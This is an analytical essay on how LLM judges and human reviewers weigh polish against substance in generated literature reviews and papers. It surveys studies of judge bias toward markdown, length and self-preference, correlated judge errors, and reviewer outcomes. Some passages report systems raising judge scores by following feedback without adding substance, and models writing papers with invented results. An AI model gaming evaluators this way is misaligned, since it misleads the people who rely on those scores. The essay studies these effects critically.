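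Because the references were kept fixed, better retrieval can't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from better organisation, comparison and analysis of the existing literature. But the same panel of three LLM judges supplied the feedback and scored the revisions, using the same rubric. If the feedback says a survey lost points for not discussing trade-offs, the system can add a paragraph about them, and the panel will probably raise the score even if the paragraph is wrong or trivial. The experiment therefore shows that a system can raise its score by following the feedback, but not that the surveys gained any substance.

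The choice of surveys is another problem, because some of the 40 probably scored low partly by bad luck, such as a phrase the judges happened to dislike. Such scores tend to rise on a second attempt even if the advice is useless (regression to the mean). A control group of equally weak surveys, revised with only a general request to improve them, would show how much the feedback contributed.

The benchmark also uses human raters and compares claims with the cited papers, but the revised surveys went through neither check. Errors are most likely in the new comparisons, because a model that may originally have read only part of each paper now has to say more about how the papers differ.

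Agents that review their own drafts have a similar weakness. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewing agent often works from the same evidence as the writing agent, so it can detect a conclusion that doesn't match the text above it, but not a search that missed an important paper. DeepSurvey's revision rounds reduce this problem somewhat, because its agents can reread passages in the original papers.

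### What newer models still find difficult

Many of the systems in these studies ran on models that are now a year or more old. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). It graded their output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

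The weaknesses Epoch describes resemble those of generated reviews. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The storm experts and the reviewers of the cross-education article also found fault with how the important points were selected. Epoch's tasks weren't literature reviews, so they are only indirect evidence that the problem persists in reviews. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor when analysing a data centre, which suggests that the difficulty varies a lot with the task.

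Models can contribute something new to a field even if the reviews they write are thin. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

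One plausible reason for the contrast is that mathematics gives clearer feedback. A proof checker rejects faulty steps, so a model can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. No program can do the same for an explanation of why two reminder studies disagree. Automatic checking can't fully explain the contrast, since nine outside mathematicians verified the unit distance result. But they could agree on whether the proof was correct, while the two storm experts couldn't agree on which of three syntheses was best.

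## Why do automated judges reward polish, and how far do they agree with experts?

Many of the scores so far come from LLM judges. If a judge scores a polished survey higher than an equally good plain one, its scores understate the gap between surface quality and substance. Researchers can check for this by changing a text's style but not its content, since a fair judge should give both versions about the same score.

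### Length and formatting

One of the oldest findings about automated judges is that they prefer longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that this preference has almost disappeared. They tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on pairs of chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But the answers in each pair also differed in content, so a dislike of rambling answers could have offset a preference for padding.

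Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept the content fixed. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another 50, the two answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. The judge could declare a tie, and an unbiased one always would. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other:

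| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama clearly preferred padded answers. With only 50 pairs, the scores for Claude and GPT-4o could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is borderline. All five models were also among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, so the two studies disagree because they measured the bias differently, not because the models improved. Soumik's measure is more relevant to surveys, since a generated survey can easily repeat the same general claims for thousands of words.

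The judges did notice missing content. When Soumik cut answers short, all five preferred the complete version in 88 to 100 percent of cases.

The preference for markdown was stronger and more widespread. This preference would be reasonable if markdown made the answers easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time, and the other four automated judges chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time. The answers were short, and nobody has run the same test on whole surveys.

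### Confident and grand style

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took research ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one in several styles. One version was wordy, one was overconfident, and one presented the idea as part of a grand vision. Human annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and found that about 93 percent kept the scientific substance.

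Four judges scored the ideas, and restyling an idea changed its score by an average of 0.57 points compared with a plain paraphrase. This average counts increases and decreases alike, so it doesn't show that the judges liked confident writing. The largest effect was on clarity, but that isn't necessarily bias, because a wordy rewrite may really be less clear.

Ji and colleagues also tested more directly whether style can outweigh substance. They made weak versions of the ideas by removing the supporting argument or adding a logical flaw, then rewrote these in persuasive language. The four judges scored the plain, sound idea higher than the persuasive, weak one in 55 percent of comparisons. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did especially badly, and the other three averaged 70 percent.

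Background reading didn't reliably help the judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the sound idea 75 percent of the time when it saw only the ideas, but 42 percent of the time when it also received the titles and abstracts of 50 related papers. None of the four judges was among the strongest models of 2026, so a stronger judge may well do better.

Even modest effects matter when a judge selects the best of many texts. Restyling the ideas changed roughly five of the 30 highest-ranked, or about 16 percent.

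### Preference for text like their own

Judges often score their own output higher than other models' output. These scores are hard to interpret because a strong model's output may simply be better. A weak judge that can't solve a question may also choose its own wrong answer even if it has no bias toward its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring, as a baseline, how often the judge prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

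In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then scored the selections. At first, seven appeared to favour their own. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues accounted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that mostly used just two adjacent scores.

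Scores were still about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called a selection "your own selection" than when it attributed the same selection to another language model, regardless of the selection's actual source.

The preference seems to be real in texts that a model has written in its own words. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each judge gave its own medical answers with the rank outside judges gave them. Every judge, without knowing who had written the answers, ranked its own higher than the outside judges did. Answers from other models in the judge's family had about the same advantage. The two studies suggest that judges respond to wording that resembles their own, although choosing story elements and answering medical questions are very different tasks.

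Familiarity may not be the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares texts that were equally predictable to the judge. Self-preference remained clear for code but almost disappeared for health questions.

For generated surveys, the more important question is whether judges prefer machine-written text in general. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with research papers. It matched 100 human submissions to a machine-learning conference with papers on the same topics written by DeepSeek models, which invented the experimental results. In the current version of the study, three judges scored both sets from 1 to 10. The machine-written papers scored higher by 0.33 points with GPT-5.5, 0.17 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest gap came from GPT-5.5, which isn't a DeepSeek model, so a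 preference for a judge's own model family can't fully explain the result.

In a small sample, people didn't share the judge's preference for machine-written papers. Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs in which the judge most favoured the machine-written paper and showed each pair to two annotators with graduate training. The annotators preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the machine-written one in 10. Because these were the judge's most extreme verdicts, the sample probably exaggerates how often judges and people disagree.

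Li and colleagues also had a model polish the human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the reported results. Polishing 40 percent of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the 6 needed for acceptance in their simulation. Some of that increase may be deserved, since clearer writing improves a paper.

All three judges also scored papers about failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers about new methods that human reviewers had scored the same. If this bias carries over to literature reviews, a review that dwells on the weaknesses of existing work would lose points for its critical analysis.

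### Why judges fall back on style

Most of these biases plausibly arise because style is often easier to judge from the text alone than substance. A judge that can't tell which of two surveys has the better analysis still has to choose one, so it relies on headings, confident phrasing and familiar wording.

Research on self-preference gives this idea some support. Chae and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes almost 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the bias also grew with text length on both health questions and code, perhaps because longer texts are harder to assess. A survey of 64,000 tokens is far longer than any text in these experiments.

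Preference tuning could be another cause. If it teaches models to write confidently, it may also teach them to reward confidence when they judge.

### LitReview Arena's test of an LLM judge

In LitReview Arena, Zhao and colleagues tested a judge on real literature reviews. They sampled 500 of the comparisons that experts had voted on and gave them to Qwen3-235B. Its prompt contained the five questions the experts had answered, but not the experts' examples or their warnings about fluency and generic future work. These are the ratings for overall usefulness:

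| Drafts | Experts | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first, while the judge ranked them eighth. The judge's ratings imply that a human draft would almost never beat one from GPT-5.2, whereas the experts' ratings imply that it would win 78 percent of the time.

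Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 between the two sets of ratings. The published ratings give 0.64, perhaps because they calculated their figure from only the 500 sampled comparisons. Either way, the human drafts cause nearly all the disagreement. Without them, the correlation for the nine systems is 0.97.

Among the nine systems, the judge's ranking correlates with the experts' at 0.98 for structure and 0.97 for research suggestions, but only 0.78 for coverage. This is the opposite of the pattern Zhao and colleagues describe, in which the judge does moderately well on coverage and worse on tasks that require synthesis. The judge, Qwen3-235B, could evidently separate weak generated reviews from better ones, but it could not identify the human drafts as better still.

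Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a bias in favour of AI-written text, which fits the results on research papers. But their test doesn't hold the content fixed, and formatting could also play a part. If the generated drafts used markdown and the human ones were plain text, a judge with a strong preference for markdown would rank the human drafts low regardless of who wrote them. Giving every draft the same format and running the judge again would show how much formatting matters.

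Stronger judges agreed more closely with the experts. With no extra guidance, the rank correlation on overall usefulness was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If these figures cover the same ten entries, neither judge can have ranked the human drafts lower than sixth. GPT-5.4 was still poor at judging claim support, with a correlation of 0.37.

### Why agreement between judges proves little

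Zhao and colleagues also gave the comparisons to DeepSeek-V3.2, which agreed with Qwen3-235B about 75 percent of the time on overall usefulness and between 74 and 78 percent on the other questions. This agreement doesn't confirm that either model judged well. Two judges that always chose the tidier draft would agree every time, and both would prefer the list of reminder studies to the paragraph that compares them.

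The figures suggest that something like this happened. Qwen3-235B matched the experts on overall usefulness 60.6 percent of the time. Suppose the two judges made their mistakes independently. Even if DeepSeek had matched the experts every time, it would have agreed with Qwen only 60.6 percent of the time. Since the actual figure is 74.7 percent, the judges must often have departed from the experts in the same direction. (The scoring of tied votes lowers the 60.6 somewhat, but it could explain the difference only if more than half of the expert votes were ties or "both bad".)

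Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports results for nine judges on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same evidence is

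n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Choosing more varied judges may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and neither using different model families nor varying the prompt style removed the shared errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves, which could lead a whole panel to favour machine-written text.

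Repeating the test with the same judge doesn't solve the problem either. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B each gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same pairs again, yet both were clearly influenced by which answer came first.

### Did the judge beat the experts on research suggestions?

In one result that seems to favour the judge, Qwen3-235B matched the experts on research suggestions 62.0 percent of the time, while pairs of experts matched each other 55.6 percent of the time.

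The two figures may not use the same scoring. When the expert vote was a tie or "both bad", the judge received half a point whatever it answered. For pairs of experts, Zhao and colleagues report only a "mean pairwise accuracy" and don't explain how neutral votes count. The published figures fit either 36 pairs of votes without half points or 18 pairs with them. The comparison may also favour the judge because, where several experts had voted on the same drafts, Zhao and colleagues used the majority verdict, which is more reliable than one person's vote.

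Even with identical scoring, there are probably too few pairs of expert votes to separate the two figures.

A judge can also agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other without having more expertise than they do. If each expert independently picks the better draft two thirds of the time, two experts will agree 55.6 percent of the time, either because both are right or because both are wrong. A perfect judge would agree with each expert 66.7 percent of the time. So the low agreement between experts limits how well any judge can score, and a score of 62.0 percent doesn't show that the judge is better or worse than a typical expert.

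### Why did DeepSurvey-Bench find such high agreement?

In DeepSurvey-Bench, Zhang and colleagues report much better results for LLM judges. Two doctoral students and an experienced researcher scored 40 generated surveys for academic value, and their scores agreed with those of the LLM panel at a kappa above 0.80. The criteria included comparison, critical analysis and research gaps, similar to the questions on which Zhao and colleagues found Qwen3-235B unreliable.

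The choice of statistic doesn't explain the difference. If a judge chooses between two drafts that are each better about half the time, matching the experts 60.6 percent of the time corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.21. The fact that one study scored single surveys and the other ranked systems doesn't explain it either. Rankings average out random errors, so they should raise a judge's agreement with experts, but Zhao and colleagues' judge did worse.

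Each of Zhang and colleagues' three judges agreed with the human raters about equally well on its own, at 0.85 to 0.86, so using a panel does not explain the agreement either. An earlier version of the benchmark used GPT-5.1 as the only judge and reported kappas of 0.76 to 0.82 on 20 surveys.

#### Human drafts and stronger judges

How far automated judges agree with experts depends a lot on the mix of texts. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement only on generated surveys. Qwen3-235B also ranked generated reviews much as the experts did, but its ranking diverged from theirs when human drafts were included.

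Including human texts doesn't always cause this problem, though. Zhang and colleagues' panel scored the human surveys well above the generated ones. Annotators had already given those human surveys high scores on the same criteria, and the generated ones came from 2024 models. The difference may therefore have been easier to see than the one between human drafts and GPT-5.2's. In SurveyBench, judges with no reference to compare against gave the human surveys slightly lower content scores than the generated ones.

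The strength of the judge matters too. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Qwen3-235B when given no more guidance, so the minimal prompt can't be the only reason for Qwen's poor result. The models on Zhang and colleagues' panel were about as strong as those two.

#### A shared rubric

It's harder to say how much the rubric contributed. Zhang and colleagues gave the human raters and the judges the same description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. If naming several future directions earns a 4, a person and a model can both count the directions and agree, even if none of them is useful. Zhao and colleagues' experts had to decide for themselves which research gaps were important.

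A rubric that only the judge uses seems to help less. Soumik added a five-criterion rubric to a minimal prompt, but it wasn't among the changes that significantly improved agreement with human preferences. Guo and colleagues' judge had a separate rubric for each discipline, but its content ranking correlated with experts' pairwise choices at only 0.10. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the rubric didn't weaken self-preference, and any increase was too small to suggest that rubrics control it.

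Changing the prompt can still improve a model's agreement with experts. In LitReview Arena, adding examples of expert verdicts and research gaps to Qwen3-235B's prompt raised its correlation with experts on overall usefulness from 0.47 to 0.79. But no study has had the same experts judge the same surveys both with a detailed rubric and by free choice, so the existing data can't show how much of the agreement in DeepSurvey-Bench comes from models and experts using the same rubric.

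Both versions of DeepSurvey-Bench report high agreement between judges and people, but they rank SurveyX differently, which is a reason to be careful with that agreement. In the January 2026 version, GPT-5.1 scored SurveyX lowest for academic value among the three systems running on GPT-4o, with an average of 3.31 against about 3.6 for AutoSurvey and SurveyForge. In the current version, both the panel and the human raters put SurveyX first. Anyone who relied on the reported agreement to choose a system would have picked SurveyForge in January and would pick SurveyX now. The surveys, raters and judges may all have changed between versions, so both sets of scores could be right.

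## Does polished writing mislead human reviewers too?

Human reviewers may also mistake polish for substance. Editors and peer reviewers have long taken polished prose as a rough sign of careful research, because writing it took time and some command of the subject. A language model can now produce similar prose in seconds. If reviewers still rely on polish as a sign of quality, weak but polished papers should have become easier to publish.

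The largest study of this question is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) dating from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

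### How to detect LLM use and measure complexity

Authors rarely say whether they used a language model, so Kusumegi and colleagues estimated it from each paper's abstract. For each repository, they took 2,000 abstracts a month from January to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. Comparing the two versions showed which words are more common in rewritten sentences. They then treated every later abstract as a mixture of the two kinds of text. If P(x) is the probability of sentence x given the human word frequencies and Q(x) is its probability given the rewritten ones, the estimated LLM share α is the value between 0 and 1 that maximises

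Σ log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x))

over the sentences of the abstract. A preprint from 2023 or later counted as LLM-assisted if α was above 0.1.

For writing complexity, they reversed the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, a common readability formula:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

Word length affects the score most. Going from 1.8 to 2.0 syllables per word adds about 17 points, while adding five words to every sentence adds about 5. The formula doesn't measure whether a text is clear or whether the long words are well chosen, so it captures only one aspect of polish.

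The study used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality. This part of the study covers only the roughly 264,000 of its 2.1 million manuscripts that were written since 2023.

### Complex writing stopped predicting success

LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average in all three repositories. More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without detected LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers.

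The table shows approximate changes in the odds of publication for a 10-point rise in complexity, calculated from the study's rounded regression coefficients. The adjusted figures account for each preprint's field and posting month. The month matters because LLM use was growing, so LLM-assisted preprints tended to be newer and had less time to get published.

| Repository | No detected LLM use | LLM-assisted | No detected LLM use, adjusted | LLM-assisted, adjusted |
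|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +4% | −9% | +2% | −2% |
| bioRxiv | +2% | −4% | +2% | −2% |
| SSRN | +8% | −5% | +6% | −3% |

The direction reverses in every repository, but the effects are small. For an arXiv paper with an even chance of publication, a 2 percent change in the odds shifts that chance by half a percentage point. Kusumegi and colleagues call the contrast sharp, a word that describes its direction better than its size.

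They found the same reversal for other features of style, including promotional words and participial clauses (phrases such as "highlighting the need for"), but it was much weaker for sentence length. Long words and promotional words therefore seem to matter more than long sentences.

Publication is a crude measure because many good papers were still under review in June 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public even for rejected papers. They used the reviewers' ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, from 28,000 reviews. A 10-point rise in complexity was associated with ratings about 0.05 points higher for papers without detected LLM use and about 0.03 points lower for LLM-assisted ones. The coefficients imply that LLM-assisted papers with a reading-ease score of about 30 got the same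 ratings as other papers, and that only those with harder abstracts did worse.

### Did the reviewers see through the prose?

Editors who once used sophisticated writing as a rough guide to merit can no longer rely on it, because among LLM-assisted papers it is weakly associated with lower merit. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-generated language often disguises weak science, but it can't have misled these reviewers much, since they gave the complex LLM-assisted papers lower scores. Readers who see only the abstract might be misled more easily, because reviewers can also check the methods and results.

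Reviewers could have rejected the papers for their methods, regardless of the prose. Within the LLM-assisted group, the complexity of the prose may partly reflect how much of it the model wrote, and authors who hand over most of the writing may also do weaker research.

These data also can't show how many weak papers got through, because reviewers decided both publication and ratings. A weak paper that fooled them would count as a good one. A direct test would show different reviewers the same paper in a plain and a polished version, as researchers have done with LLM judges.

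Kusumegi and colleagues state that their analysis does not identify causal effects. Authors who use LLMs may differ from those who don't in many ways that also affect publication. The detector is also imperfect. Its scores correlate at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but only at 0.15 to 0.30 with those of another method. It almost certainly misses text that authors edited heavily after a model wrote it. Careful users are therefore more likely to end up in the group without detected LLM use, which makes the LLM-assisted group look worse. The data also end before reasoning models and deep research agents arrived, so they don't show how reviewers respond to the more capable models of 2026.

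In *PNAS*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet criticized a different finding from the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, that authors posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints after their first detected use of an LLM, depending on the repository. They objected that an author who posts several papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged. The method therefore tends to date adoption to a busy month and compare what follows with a quiet month, which can create an apparent rise even if LLMs have no effect.

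Kusumegi and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) that the problem is real but too small to explain the whole increase. For example, authors with a flagged paper in 2023 posted about 17 percent more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. That comparison has no control group, so a general rise in submissions could account for some of the difference. Kusumegi and colleagues also point out that the critique does not affect the study's other findings, including the result on writing complexity.

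### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Reviewers of a research proposal may be easier to impress than reviewers of a finished paper, because they have to guess at the results. Two linked studies show how experts' guesses changed once results were available.

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of ideas on the same topics and ranked them, and the team used the top ones. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and a member of the team checked that the human proposals had kept their content. Across all conditions, 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

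On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The model's ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55), but only 0.17 points higher overall. All the proposals had the same style, so polished prose can't explain the lead in novelty. Length might explain part of it, because the model's proposals averaged 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones and may have looked more thorough.

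The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). The reviewers agreed with each other little more than chance, at 56 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50. Reviewers of language-model papers at ICLR 2024, who could see results, reached 72 percent on the same measure.

The second study put the ideas into practice. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. The table compares the scores of the same 43 ideas at both stages:

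| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | Model ideas, proposed | Model ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each of the four criteria. The human ideas lost 0.63 points on the overall score and barely changed on the other three criteria. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant on every criterion. The human ideas ended up slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

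Some of the drop is probably regression to the mean. Before anyone carried them out, the 24 model ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the model's ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas started slightly below the human average. These uneven starting points could account for up to about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two drops in effectiveness, which is less than half.

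The written reviews help explain the rest. When reviewers read the proposals, many assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and small improvements.

The model also tended to propose impractical studies. One proposal called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a system's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper counted that as a weakness. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six of the 24 model ideas, but excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

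Experts therefore overrated the model's ideas even though the writing style didn't reveal which ideas were the model's. A proposal can look original and promising for reasons that have little to do with its prose. The ideas all concerned prompting language models and came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may differ in other fields or with newer models.

### What editors saw in 2026

The most detailed account from a journal covers *Organization Science*, which publishes research on management. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, an editorial by the journal's AI task force, analysed 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored each abstract with a commercial detector, Pangram, from 0 (human) to 100 percent (AI). Submissions have risen by 42 percent since the release of ChatGPT, and abstracts with signs of AI writing account for nearly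 all of the increase. These are the outcomes since then:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors rejected 62 percent of the submissions with scores above 30 percent without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43 percent of those below. (The editorial's text puts this difference at nearly 30 percentage points, but its own counts give 19.)

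The last column makes the most AI-written papers look somewhat worse than they are. About a third of those sent to reviewers had no recorded outcome, probably because they were still under review. Among papers with a decision after review, the journal invited authors to revise 15 percent of those in the highest group and 23 percent of those in the lowest.

As in the *Science* study, heavy LLM use was associated with worse outcomes, so the text didn't fool the editors in most cases. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors judged the papers' quality without recognising the AI writing, but they didn't test this. Editors who recognised the style might have rejected some papers partly because of it, in which case the rejection rates would overstate how weak the research was.

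Gartenberg and colleagues treat a low reading-ease score as a sign of poor writing, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues treat it as a traditional signal of merit. At *Organization Science*, papers with more readable abstracts were less likely to be rejected immediately, even after adjustment for the AI score. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite for papers without detected LLM use. Complex prose may have helped in some fields and hurt in others. Neither study measures fluency directly.

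Other accounts from 2026 rest more on experience than on data. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, Anna Wexler describes manuscripts whose fluent prose can hide weak reasoning or inadequate evidence (summarised in Bresnahan, 2026, *LLMs and the work of science*). Finding these weaknesses takes time, and editors pass much of that work to overloaded reviewers, some of whom now use AI themselves.

Experience in computer architecture, the design of processors and other hardware, seems to differ. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) says that poor submissions to the field's major conferences used to be hard to understand even with effort, but now obviously lack depth. If that is right, fluent writing can also make a shallow paper easier to recognise, because reviewers no longer have to work out what the authors meant. Both accounts could be true, since reviewers can spot a missing argument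 more easily than a plausible but wrong one.

### Does LLM use itself say anything about quality?

Bresnahan shares Wexler's concern but argues that readers can infer very little about whether research is good from an LLM's involvement alone. It matters more what the researchers tested, whether the evidence supports their conclusions, whether others can reproduce the work, and whether the authors understand it and take responsibility for it.

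The figures from *Organization Science* partly support this view. Papers with AI scores of 15 to 30 percent did at least as well as those with lower scores. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score was no longer statistically significantly associated with the decision. The high rejection rates may therefore reflect who relies heavily on AI more than how AI affects a given author's work. It is also possible that too few authors had papers with both high and low AI scores to detect an effect. In *Organization Science Editorial on AI in the Review Process*, a post announcing the editorial, the editors call themselves avid users of AI and say they make no judgement about its use.

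Supporters also argue that LLMs help researchers who write in a second language. The estimates by Kusumegi and colleagues are consistent with this. On bioRxiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted an estimated 89 percent more papers after their first detected LLM use, compared with 40 percent more for authors with white names at institutions in English-speaking countries. These estimates use the adoption dates that Renault and colleagues criticised, and they count papers posted, not accepted.

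Gartenberg and colleagues found no such benefit in the editors' first decisions. The rate of rejection without review was about 32 percentage points higher for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries than for other teams, after adjustment for readability and AI use. Higher AI scores were associated with more of these rejections, to about the same degree in both groups. Among papers that reached reviewers, higher scores were associated with more rejections only for teams with a member in an English-speaking country. LLMs may still save authors outside those countries a great deal of time, but there is no sign that using them made acceptance more likely at this journal.

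## How can an evaluation separate polish from substance?

LLM judges and human reviewers can both mistake polish for substance, so a high score could reflect either. Before relying on a metric, an evaluator can test it by changing only the polish of a review, or only its substance, and measuring how much the score changes.

### Do scores fall when the reasoning gets worse?

In *DREAM* (February 2026), Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues tested substance separately from polish, using reports by a deep research agent. The agent wrote two reports from the same sources on each of ten questions, such as how climate change will affect crop yields in major exporting countries. One report was sound, and the other was just as fluent but contained deliberate flaws, including circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences and cherry-picked evidence.

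DREAM compared flawed reports with sound counterparts using RACE, an existing LLM-judged metric. For each question, a language model writes weighted criteria for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and a judge scores the report on them. On average, RACE scores were only about 9 percent lower for the flawed reports, and several flawed reports scored higher than their sound counterparts. Scores on DREAM's own metric, Reasoning Quality, were about 40 percent lower for the flawed reports.

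Reasoning Quality relies on agents that can search the web. One agent writes difficult questions about the topic, each with a plan for which argument to extract from the report, what outside evidence to look for and how to compare the two. A second agent carries out the plan and scores the report, starting at 10 and deducting points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence. For a review of the reminder studies, the second agent might check whether one-day reminders work in every kind of clinic. It would find Brandt's rural result and deduct points if the review relied only on Alder's.

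These deductions closely match the planted flaws. An unsupported causal claim is an unsupported inference, and cherry-picking means ignoring counter-evidence. The experiment therefore shows that the metric detects the faults it was built for, but not that it can recognise a thin review. A review that lists findings without drawing conclusions might lose few points, because it contains little reasoning to fault.

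The comparison is also somewhat unfair to RACE. Part of its score is for readability and following instructions, and the flawed reports were as good as the sound ones at both. Like the GRADE score in Bloom-Eval, RACE also divides a report's points by the combined points of that report and a reference report, which compresses differences. If a report starts level with the reference, a 9 percent fall in its RACE score means that its underlying points fell by about 17 percent. That is still much less than 40 percent, and the compression doesn't explain why some flawed reports scored higher.

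Ten pairs are a small sample, and the questions were general (one was about ice cream sales in a heatwave), not topics for literature reviews. People rated the agent's questions and plans 0.93 out of 1, but Ben Avraham and colleagues did not compare the resulting scores with experts' judgements of the same reports.

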